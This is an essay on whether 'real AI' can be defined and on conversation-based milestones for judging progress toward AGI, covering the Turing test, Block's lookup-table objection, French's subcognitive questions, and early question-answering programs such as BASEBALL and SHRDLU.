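# Intelligent conversation and other milestones for judging progress toward general AI

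## The claim that real AI cannot be defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to build machines able to do things that require intelligence in people. For most of its history the field has produced narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or one kind of task that cannot apply their skill to others until somebody rebuilds them. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, could not play cards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system able to do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can do. People disagree about exactly what that range includes. For a long time only a few specialists cared, but the dispute spread to company contracts and presidential orders after the arrival of large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn to predict the next word of a text and can write, program and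 sit exams.

People have been predicting the date of general AI for about as long as the field has existed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight" (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Scientific American, 2024). Some people object that all such forecasts are meaningless because nobody can define real AI, so nobody can say when it will come. Researchers have taken this objection seriously and looked for substitutes they can check, from a conversation that passes for human to a scale of levels. Whether any substitute answers the objection depends on what exactly the objection claims.

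### How the goal got its name

The goal of building general AI is older than the term. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction kept since 2007, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and an early member of the AGI research community, recounts that AI began with the goal of building a "thinking machine" (Wang, 2007). The problem proved very hard, and in the 1970s and 1980s the field mostly turned to special-purpose solutions for particular domains. By the 1990s, a researcher who still wanted to build a thinking machine needed another word for it.

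Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, defined "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

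Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on broadly capable AI, under the provisional title "Real AI". According to Goertzel (2011), *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he thought that title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He did not love the phrase, because he thought no real system would ever be totally general and nobody had a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means outside highly abstract mathematics.

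So the man who did most to spread the term conceded from the start the point on which the objection rests.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. There is no agreed definition of intelligence, and therefore none of real AI.
2. Without an agreed definition, nobody can say whether or when real AI has arrived.
3. A date for an event that nobody could recognise can be neither right nor wrong.
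4. Therefore nobody can assess a forecast of when real AI will arrive.

The conclusion follows if the three steps before it hold.

### Many definitions, no agreement

People clearly disagree about how to define intelligence. Goertzel mentions a paper, co-written by Legg, that collects more than seventy definitions. The differences are not only in wording. Wang sorts research projects by what they try to copy from people: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the capability to solve hard problems, a set of mental functions such as learning and perceiving, or some general principle of rationality. A project that succeeds at one of these may make no progress on another, and the best approach to one is usually a poor approach to the rest.

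*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that AGI cannot be defined simply as "human-level" AI, because the term is a sociological comparison. People vary enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way of combining scores across them, and no fixed budget of time and resources for the comparison.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) goes further and argues that more evidence about machines will not end the disagreement. It borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea that some concepts in politics, art and morals are "essentially contested". To apply such a concept is to praise as well as describe. The concept has several parts, which users weigh differently, and rival parties apply it knowing that others apply it otherwise. Competent people go on disagreeing about it even when they share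 all the facts. Aguilera Briones does not insist that intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions, but he predicts from the partial fit that the dispute over AGI will outlast any particular advance.

He illustrates the dispute with the claim that the generative systems of 2023–2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He then sorts current definitions by what they count as an achievement and considers whether the claim holds under each.

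| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a set of tasks | Popular talk of being "better than the average person" | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Replacement of paid human work | OpenAI's 2018 charter | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Position on a grid of depth and breadth | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | No: the systems sat on the first rung, "Emerging" |
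| The full profile of human mental abilities | A 2025 proposal based on psychological testing | No: they fell far short on long-term memory, among other things |
| Efficiency in learning unfamiliar skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | No: the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% |
| Nothing; a single threshold is a mistake | Critics of the whole idea | No verdict |

The same systems get a yes and several noes, depending on the definition, even if everyone accepts the test results. The "yes" also depends on which humans, tasks and conditions are used for comparison, and the claim doesn't specify them. Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions alone, and he says others need to repeat the exercise before anyone treats it as validated. The systems he scored are also out of date, but what happened in September 2026 fits his prediction rather well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra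 needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a later edition of Chollet's test, and the foundation that runs the test still declined to call the model AGI.

One objection is that a definition exists and AI researchers have not looked for it. Psychologists who measure mental abilities have long observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive problem tend to do well on others, and they attribute this to a common factor, *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AI debate has largely ignored this work. The complaint is fair, but researchers who study the mind also disagree about general intelligence. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that tests of general intelligence capture the culture and conditions of their time. The psychologist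 Alison Gopnik denied that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

The objection does show, however, that the argument confuses two claims. It is true that nobody agrees on a definition of real AI, but false that nobody can define it, since Gubrud did so in 1997 and plenty of others have since. People lack a reason to all adopt the same definition, and the slogan that real AI cannot be defined gets much of its force from treating that lack of agreement as an inability to define the term.

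### Recognising what one cannot define

Events in September 2026 seemed to support the argument that, without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody could tell whether it had arrived. On 3 September, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, then declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, the researchers' own association, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

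Even with billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft did not settle on a definition of AGI either. Their agreement once tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. By September 2026, according to Huxiu, they had replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term.

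People can, however, recognise many things they cannot define. Hardly anyone could give a watertight definition of a game, a joke or a chair, and biologists study life while still arguing over what it is. Intelligence may not need a definition first either. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*. They point out that people credit one another with general intelligence every day on the basis of accumulating evidence, without a definition or a decisive test. According to Johnson, in a University of California account of the article, they propose three tiers of evidence for machines: basic literacy and adequate conversation; then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; then revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues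 judge that leading models had already met the first two, and conclude that general intelligence is here.

People can recognize chairs without defining them because they agree about nearly every chair, but they disagree about whether current AI systems are AGI. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) interviewed two people who know the field well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came with the first large language models, while Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it still lacked a creative spark. Test results are also harder to interpret for machines than for people. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't test, but Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in 2024 that the same score from a machine does not guarantee the same breadth of ability.

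Still, no one thinks that a chess program is generally intelligent. If a machine could do everything that any person can do, without help, most of those now arguing would stop, apart from those who also require consciousness or reject the notion of general intelligence. The dispute is about systems between these extremes, including those of 2026. The argument therefore shows that examining the disputed systems more closely cannot settle whether they qualify, but it does not show that nobody could ever recognise general AI.

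### Dates without an event

Marking a forecast right or wrong requires comparing it with what happened. If there is no fact about whether real AI arrived in 2040, then "real AI by 2040" was never a forecast in the ordinary sense. Surveys of AI experts show how much the predicted date depends on the wording. Aguilera Briones cites a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same thing, the date at which experts give even odds is 2116, 69 years later.

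Yet those figures also give a reason to doubt the claim. Each date is tied to a description, and anyone alive in 2047 can check whether unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People will argue about borderline cases, but the forecast will be plainly wrong if human plumbers are still in demand. A forecast of a vaguely defined event can still fail, just as "the war will be over by Christmas" can fail badly although historians differ about the day the war ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year of AGI. Such disagreement would make a bet on a particular spring impossible to settle, but it matters much less to a claim about this century.

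The objection still shows that forecasters should describe the event they are predicting. It applies to "AGI by 2030" when no description is attached, and two people who give different dates may not be disagreeing, since they may have different events in mind. Sceptics should describe the event too. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that those who deny that AGI is possible must have some definition in mind. If no date for real AI can be right or wrong, then "never" and "not yet" can't be right or wrong either.

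### The AI effect

Even if everyone agreed on a description of real AI, the agreement might not last, because people tend to stop calling an ability "intelligence" once machines have it. This tendency is known as the AI effect. Chess is the standard example. It was seen as a mark of thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered less to discussions of intelligence. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI and are now phone features. In the Turing test, a judge talks by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. It was the best-known test of machine intelligence for decades, but when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, the achievement barely made the news, according to Scientific American. The same article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real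 intelligence" in this way to keep it unique to humans.

The undefinability argument is much stronger if the goal moves every time a machine reaches it. The earlier steps rely on people not having agreed on a goal, and in principle they could agree on one. But agreement doesn't help if the goal keeps moving. In the extreme case, "real AI" just means whatever people can do and machines cannot. Real AI can then never arrive, so any predicted date for it is wrong.

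People who drop a milestone once a machine reaches it are not always moving the goalposts. In 1990 a sensible person could believe that only a generally intelligent machine would ever play championship chess. Deep Blue refuted that belief. People who then stopped treating chess as evidence of general intelligence had learned something, and their goal had not changed. Gubrud's definition dates from 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and no chess computer came anywhere near meeting it. The pseudonymous newsletter writer gus1365199 writes of "false summits" in *Summits and Goalposts* and calls the usual complaint about moving goalposts too quick. This defence works as long as the person rejecting a milestone can name what the machine lacks. That was easy with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Someone who denies that a system that writes, programs and proves theorems is generally intelligent,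 but cannot name what it lacks, has moved the goal.

The standard for the label can also be lowered. Musser notes that AI laboratories, which have an interest in reaching AGI, now try to collapse the distinction between machine and human that earlier critics worked to preserve. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to write "superintelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". The new word keeps the old legal definition for now, as Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out. To guard against shifts in either direction, Aguilera Briones proposes fixing the threshold before the results come in, recording any change, and applying the change only to later results.

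### Three ways to reply

The phrase "real AI" alone cannot support a forecast, but a researcher can still give the goal an operational definition, one that states what to do and what to observe in order to decide whether the term applies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which goes part of the way but leaves open which work, how much supervision and at what cost. Filling such gaps makes a definition easier to check, but more people will then object that it is not what they meant by intelligence. Several groups have put numbers on AGI despite this.

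Another approach is to use a test instead of a definition. In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about how they perform in conversation. People can then agree on whether a machine passed without agreeing on what intelligence is. The risk is that a machine will pass without having the ability the test was meant to detect.

Or the researcher can divide the goal into stages. A milestone is a described event or performance that observers can agree has or has not happened, and a staged definition uses a series of milestones in place of a single definition of the final goal. Deep Blue's victory was a milestone, and a machine that talks as well as a three-year-old would be another. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, complains that researchers talk easily about narrow and general intelligence but have almost no language for what lies between,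 a gap that stages would fill. People who will never agree on a definition of the final goal may still agree that a machine has reached a particular milestone. They could then forecast milestones and check whether machines reach them, provided that the milestones lead toward the final goal.

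## Conversation as a substitute for a definition

The best-known way of doing without a definition is also among the oldest. Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He granted that one ought to begin by defining "machine" and "think". But if those words mean whatever people commonly use them to mean, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he called absurd. So he gave no definition of thinking and asked instead how well a machine could do in a certain game.

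### The imitation game

The game starts with three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. They type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and may lie about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help, but saying that she is the woman does little good, since the man can say the same.

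Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Some commentators conclude that the machine must pretend to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, because later in the paper the machine's rival is a man. Copeland thinks the man-and-woman game serves as the baseline, so a machine does well if it fools interrogators as often as the man does.

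Typing also keeps the machine's body out of the contest. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can raise almost any subject. In one sample exchange, the machine declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It then takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explained that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

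Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing responded by imagining an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies, "It wouldn't scan." The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine objects that "nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day". The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine answers that the phrase means "a typical winter's day, rather than a special one like Christmas".

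The machine's first reply is to the point, since "a spring day" would not fit the metre. When the examiner proposes an alternative that does fit, the machine defends the line on different grounds. It also relies on things English readers know that nobody has explained to it, such as the poor reputation of winter days and why Christmas is an exception. Turing remarked that examiners hold interviews of this kind to find out whether somebody understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

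Turing also predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so the prediction could come true even if interrogators still did better than chance.

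Turing was too optimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the programs that entered an annual contest around the end of the century came nowhere near his standard, and not very subtle questions exposed them. At least some forecasts about machine intelligence can therefore be assessed, since this one gave a date, a time limit and a percentage, and it turned out wrong. It was, however, a forecast about a game. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This second forecast was about common usage, even though he had just refused to consult it.

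### Turing on the radio

Turing returned to the game in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He said that he didn't want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He added, "I don't really see that we need to agree on a definition at all." In his view, people only had to decide which properties of a brain they wanted to discuss, and its having the consistency of cold porridge was not one of them. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, reports that several listeners complained to the BBC about the missing definition.

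The 1952 broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* replaces the single interrogator of the 1950 test with a jury, which questions one hidden party at a time. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes the hidden party really is a man, so jurors can't play safe by answering "machine" every time. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Jurors can ask anything, and the machine can use any trick. In Proudfoot's view, that includes posing as a foreigner who doesn't know the local culture.

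Newman asked when a machine would stand a chance with "no questions barred", and Turing said that it would take at least 100 years. Proudfoot uses this answer against the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass his test by 2000. His prediction for 2000 is compatible with the longer estimate because it concerned five minutes with an average interrogator who need only be wrong three times in ten, which is a much easier trial than an hour with a determined jury.

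### Definition or sufficient condition

Many readers have still taken the game for a definition. Copeland quotes Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, and the psychologist Robert French, who both call it an operational definition of thinking or intelligence. He also quotes the philosopher Ned Block, who calls it a behaviourist definition, meaning one that equates intelligence with a kind of outward behaviour.

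Copeland argues against them by citing the 1952 broadcast and an argument from the 1950 paper. In the paper, Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would stand out in conversation and lose the game, so thinking cannot simply mean success in the game. At most, success is a sufficient condition for thinking, since some things that think may not succeed. Similarly, breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive, but a patient on a ventilator is alive too.

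The texts favour Copeland, and even Block grants that Turing would have settled for a sufficient condition. People who disagree about what thinking is could therefore still accept the game as a test. A pass would show that a thinking machine existed, but repeated failures would not show that none existed, because a thinking machine might be bad at pretending.

The philosopher James Moor reads the game more weakly. In his view, which Proudfoot describes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, a pass is strong evidence of intelligence that later evidence can overturn. Proudfoot herself thinks that, for Turing, the judges' reactions partly determine whether a machine is intelligent. In a 1948 report, Turing described an experiment in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a set of written rules that an operator works through by hand, and may find it hard to tell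 which. He concluded that intelligence is an "emotional concept", which depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the thing observed. One person might call a machine intelligent, while another who had found out its rules might not. If Proudfoot is right, the choice of judges partly determines whether a machine counts as intelligent.

### Six settings

Anyone who runs a conversation test has to choose six settings, including the judge. Proudfoot (2024) points out in *The Turing Test* that Turing never specified how long the game should last or how many rounds it should have, and that scholars still disagree about how to score it. Turing gave fuller instructions on the other settings, and changed some of them between his paper and his broadcast.

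| Setting | What it fixes | Turing in 1950 | Turing in 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The topics open to discussion | Almost any | Any |
| Length | The time the judge has | Five minutes in the forecast, otherwise open | Open |
| Judge | Who decides | An "average" interrogator, in the forecast | A jury without expertise in machines |
| Comparison | The human beside whom the machine appears | One person, in every round | A person in some rounds, never alongside the machine |
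| Pass mark | How often the judge must be wrong | As often as in the man-and-woman game | A "considerable proportion" of the jury |
| Permitted questions | What the judge may ask or demand | Questions, but no practical demonstrations | Anything, including remarks that are not questions |

Two imaginary programs illustrate how much depends on these choices. Program A is charming and dodges anything difficult. Program B gives a sensible but slightly stiff answer to everything. For each program, a hundred judges talk to it and to a person, then say which is the program. After five minutes, 60 judges identify A and 66 identify B. After an hour, A's dodges have become obvious and 90 judges identify it, but only 68 identify B. Suppose also that interrogators in the man-and-woman game are right 63 times in 100.

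| Rule for passing | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes; judges right at most 70 times in 100 | Passes | Passes |
| Five minutes; judges right no more often than in the man-and-woman game | Passes | Fails |
| Five minutes; judges do no better than guessing | Fails | Fails |
| One hour; judges right at most 70 times in 100 | Fails | Passes |

Every row describes the same two programs. The top and bottom rows differ only in the length of questioning. An hour of questioning removes A but not B, even though B looked easier to spot after five minutes. The three upper rows differ only in the pass mark and give three different results.

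The number of judges also matters. If 100 judges guessed at random, at least 60 would be right less than 3% of the time, so 60 correct answers are hard to put down to luck. If 20 judges guessed, at least 12 would be right about a quarter of the time, so with the same 60% success rate, Program A's judges might only have been guessing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable, and separates the test from the values in Turing's forecast. So "a machine will pass the Turing test by 2030" is as incomplete as "AGI by 2030", but it is easier to fix because a forecaster can specify all six settings beforehand.

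### Sounding human, answering correctly, understanding

Even when every setting of the test is fixed, people disagree about what passing would mean, partly because "intelligent conversation" can mean sounding human, answering correctly, or understanding the subject. Judges in the imitation game score only how human the machine sounds.

Sounding human can conflict with answering correctly. Turing's machine gets a sum wrong to seem like a person. A program that instantly and correctly answered every question in an encyclopedia would be more useful than Turing's machine, but it would quickly lose the imitation game.

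Sounding human doesn't require much understanding either, at least with a judge who suspects nothing. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words and returning stock replies. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. If it found no key word, it returned to something the user had said earlier or used a line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, says the program had about two hundred lines of code and recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block concludes that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible people happen to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the secretary wasn't acting as an interrogator. A judge in Turing's game knows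 that one of the parties is a machine and is trying to identify it, and the machine has to avoid detection repeatedly.

The reply works against ELIZA, which rarely fooled anyone for long if they set out to explore its abilities. It is less clear whether a suspicious judge can detect understanding. Turing thought so, and his evidence was the conversation about the sonnet, in which someone who had only memorized answers would run out of things to say when the examiner changed the question. But Stevan Harnad wrote in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) that the philosopher John Searle had shown that a program could manipulate symbols well enough to pass the test without having a mind. Harnad called for a harder test, in which a robot must also do everything that people do with their bodies, so that its words connect with the things they refer to. He admitted that even passing this test would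 not guarantee a mind.

Of the three, only understanding brings back the problem of definition. Judges can count how often they mistake a machine for a person, and anyone can look up whether an answer is right. But people disagree about what "understanding" means nearly as much as they do about "intelligence". Someone who says that a machine converses well but understands nothing must either explain what a machine with understanding would do differently or accept that the difference lies inside the machine and that no conversation will reveal it.

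### The machine that looks everything up

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computing and AI, argued that whether a machine thinks can depend on how it works internally. They described a machine with a complete "dictionary" that lists a suitable response to every possible input, taking into account the whole conversation up to that point. This machine would pass Turing's test, but most people would not say that it was thinking.

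Block worked the idea out in detail. He started with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a limited number of words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite. Some of them read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all of those, perhaps by asking at every turn what one particular person would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on for the rest of the hour.

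Block's machine always has a sensible reply, but he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers. He compares it with a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other. Block argues that because the same behaviour can come from an intelligent process or a stupid one, no behaviour, however impressive, is enough to establish intelligence.

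An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine, and Block himself calculates how long its list would be. On an old estimate, there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing a single reply to each thing the judge might type would shorten the list to 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, because only the judge's fifty sentences would then multiply the possibilities. Even a five-minute test, in which the judge types about four sentences, would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

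Block needs only one conceivable counterexample, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Copeland answers that Turing made no such claim. If Turing held only that whatever plays the imitation game well in the actual world can think, then a machine from another possible world does not refute him. In the 1952 discussion, Newman joked about a chess routine that would find the best move if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years, and Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in the time factor.

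Other critics deny that Block's conclusion follows even if the machine could exist. Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the fault lies in what the machine does with language, so the example doesn't show that its inner workings matter. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that it is a mistake to look at the trivial program that searches the table and ignore the table. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, a programmer could convert it automatically, step by step, into a table with exactly the same replies, much as a formula can be converted into a list of its values. No team of writers would have to think up the answers. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states has no good reason to deny them to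 the converted version.

McDermott also notes that the trick works only if the test has a fixed time limit, because otherwise no finite table would be enough. The judges also must not compare their conversations, because they may notice that the same table governs all of them. Block answers that people couldn't pass a test of unlimited length either, because they eventually die.

I think Block's table succeeds as an objection to a definition of intelligence. It does little to weaken conversation as a milestone, because a milestone only has to be reliable for machines that somebody can build. The practical danger is that a program could pass without the ability being tested, which takes much less than a complete table. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest store of prepared conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and it need only do as well as the bored and inattentive people it imitates.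 McDermott refuses to count such half-specified tricks as part of the argument. He is right about the logic, but a short test with undemanding judges encourages people to build that kind of program.

### Seagulls and breakfast cereals

Unlike Block, French accepts that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. But in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he argues that only something that had lived a human life could pass.

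French tells a story about an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they agree to certify as flying anything they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly rejects a thrown pebble, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and very probably every bird that isn't a seagull. It is a test for flying like a seagull, and French argues that Turing's test is likewise a test for thinking like a human being.

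Robert French thinks a judge could expose a machine with "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations people are hardly aware of. Before the test, the judge asks a sample of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. During the test she puts the same questions to both parties, and the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average is almost certainly the human. The names are invented, so a machine cannot look them up, but English speakers find Flugblogs a terrible name for a cereal because it calls up "ugh" and "blob", and Flugly rather sweet because it resembles "snugly" and "cuddly".

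French argues that excluding subcognitive questions wouldn't help, because innocent-looking ones rely on the same associations. For example, he would ask the participants to rate dry leaves as hiding places, which is easy for anyone who played in them as a child. He also counts some of Turing's own questions as subcognitive. His later paper *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) concludes that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a person could pass the test.

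The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the complaint irrelevant because Turing claimed only that a machine able to converse as people do has the kind of intelligence they have, and he left room for other kinds. This defends the logic of the test but doesn't make it useful for forecasting. If French is right, a machine could run companies and prove theorems for decades and still fail the test on questions like the one about Flugblogs, so the date of the first pass would be almost no guide to when general AI arrived.

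Peter Turney (2001) challenged French's claim that no machine could learn these associations without living a human life. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, he set out to show that a program without a body could answer subcognitive questions by counting how often words occurred together in a huge collection of web pages. The crude program ignored how the concepts in a question relate to one another, and it failed on some simple cases. But Turney had found a plausible source for the associations, since people's writing is full of traces of them. Language models have since learned from far more text, and GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 is hard to reconcile with French's prediction, unless the judges asked too few subcognitive questions. Whether judges may ask such questions depends on how the test is set up. Turing told the BBC that the judge could ask anything, but Proudfoot reads Turing's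 test as excluding the trick questions computer scientists like to use to expose chatbots.

French had another complaint, which is harder to answer by pointing to a better program. A sparrow is less intelligent than a dog, and a dog less intelligent than an eight-year-old child, but a pass-or-fail test does not measure these differences. Proudfoot replies that changing the human player, for instance to someone younger or less fluent in the language, can make the game easier or harder. She adds that nobody knows whether a series of such games would lead researchers from simple chatbots to human-level AI.

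## Competent conversation about a limited subject

Open-ended conversations are hard to score, but a conversation about one season's baseball results is easy to score because anyone with the results can check each answer. The season's results are a bounded domain, meaning a limited subject or setting, fixed in advance, that testers stay within. "Intelligent conversation" can mean answering correctly, sounding human or understanding, and a test in a bounded domain measures only the first.

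This makes it an attractive first stage, since questions such as who won a game in July have undisputed answers. Some early researchers defined understanding this way. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, a 1964 program, solved school algebra problems stated in English. Bobrow wrote, in a report excerpted on the programming-history site HOPL, that a computer "understands" a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on the information in them. Anyone can apply that definition, but it covers only the subset. Researchers hoped to start with a small subject and keep enlarging it, or add others to it.

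### A season of baseball

Green, Wolf and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built one of the first such programs and described it in *Baseball* (1961). It stored the date, place, teams and scores of every American League game in one year. The user typed a question in English on punched cards. The program looked up each word in a dictionary, grouped the words into phrases, and reduced the question to a "specification list" that marked the unknown value. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then searched for matching games and printed the unknown value.

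Some questions took more than one search. To count the days in July when eight teams played, the program first listed the teams that played on each day and counted them. It then searched that list for days with a count of eight and counted those days.

The limited subject made the program's task much easier. The dictionary gave "did" and "play" no meaning, which caused no trouble because playing was the only thing teams did in the data. The program could not handle "and", "or" or "not", words like "most" and "highest", or questions about winning streaks. It could still answer millions of questions, and it usually rejected those it couldn't handle. It also printed the specification list so that users could check whether it had misinterpreted their questions.

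Green and colleagues thought they had kept the program general enough to move to another subject, such as voting records, with only a few new routines, but said they could not be sure until they had tried it.

### The blocks world

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 doctoral thesis, could hold a conversation as well as answer single questions. Its subject was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, which a simulated robot arm could move around. Winograd explained in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that the program combined grammatical analysis with information about the rest of the conversation and about the world. Winograd (1973) objected to studying sentences in isolation, because people almost never use language that way.

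The program's parser worked out the grammar of a sentence, its model of the scene listed facts such as which block was red and what stood on it, and its planner broke a goal into smaller goals. Winograd's demonstration dialogue shows how they worked together.

The user begins with "Pick up a big red block." The parser identifies a command and the phrase that describes its object. The word "a" means that any big red block will do, so the program searches the model and finds one. The planner's rule for grasping requires the top of the object to be clear, but the model shows a green block on top of the red one. The planner therefore adds the goal of clearing the red block, finds an empty space for the green one, moves it there, and then picks up the red one. The program updates the model and replies "OK".

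Next the user types "Grasp the pyramid." This time "the" implies one particular pyramid, but the model contains three and nobody has mentioned any of them. The program therefore doesn't start the planner and replies that it doesn't understand which pyramid the user means.

The user then asks it to find a block taller than the one it is holding and put it into the box. The program interprets "the one" as "the block" and looks up that block's height in the model. "It" could refer to either block. The program assumes the user means the taller one, says so, and carries out the command.

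Later in the dialogue the user asks why the program picked up a green pyramid, and it answers, "To get rid of it." It could answer because it recorded every action along with the goal the action served, and it handled "why" questions by looking up the next goal above the action.

The dialogue is impressive, but it was a demonstration, not a trial. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled working through it line by line. He said the program would probably answer a question that closely resembled one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make the program good enough to hand to somebody else.

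### Questions about moon rocks

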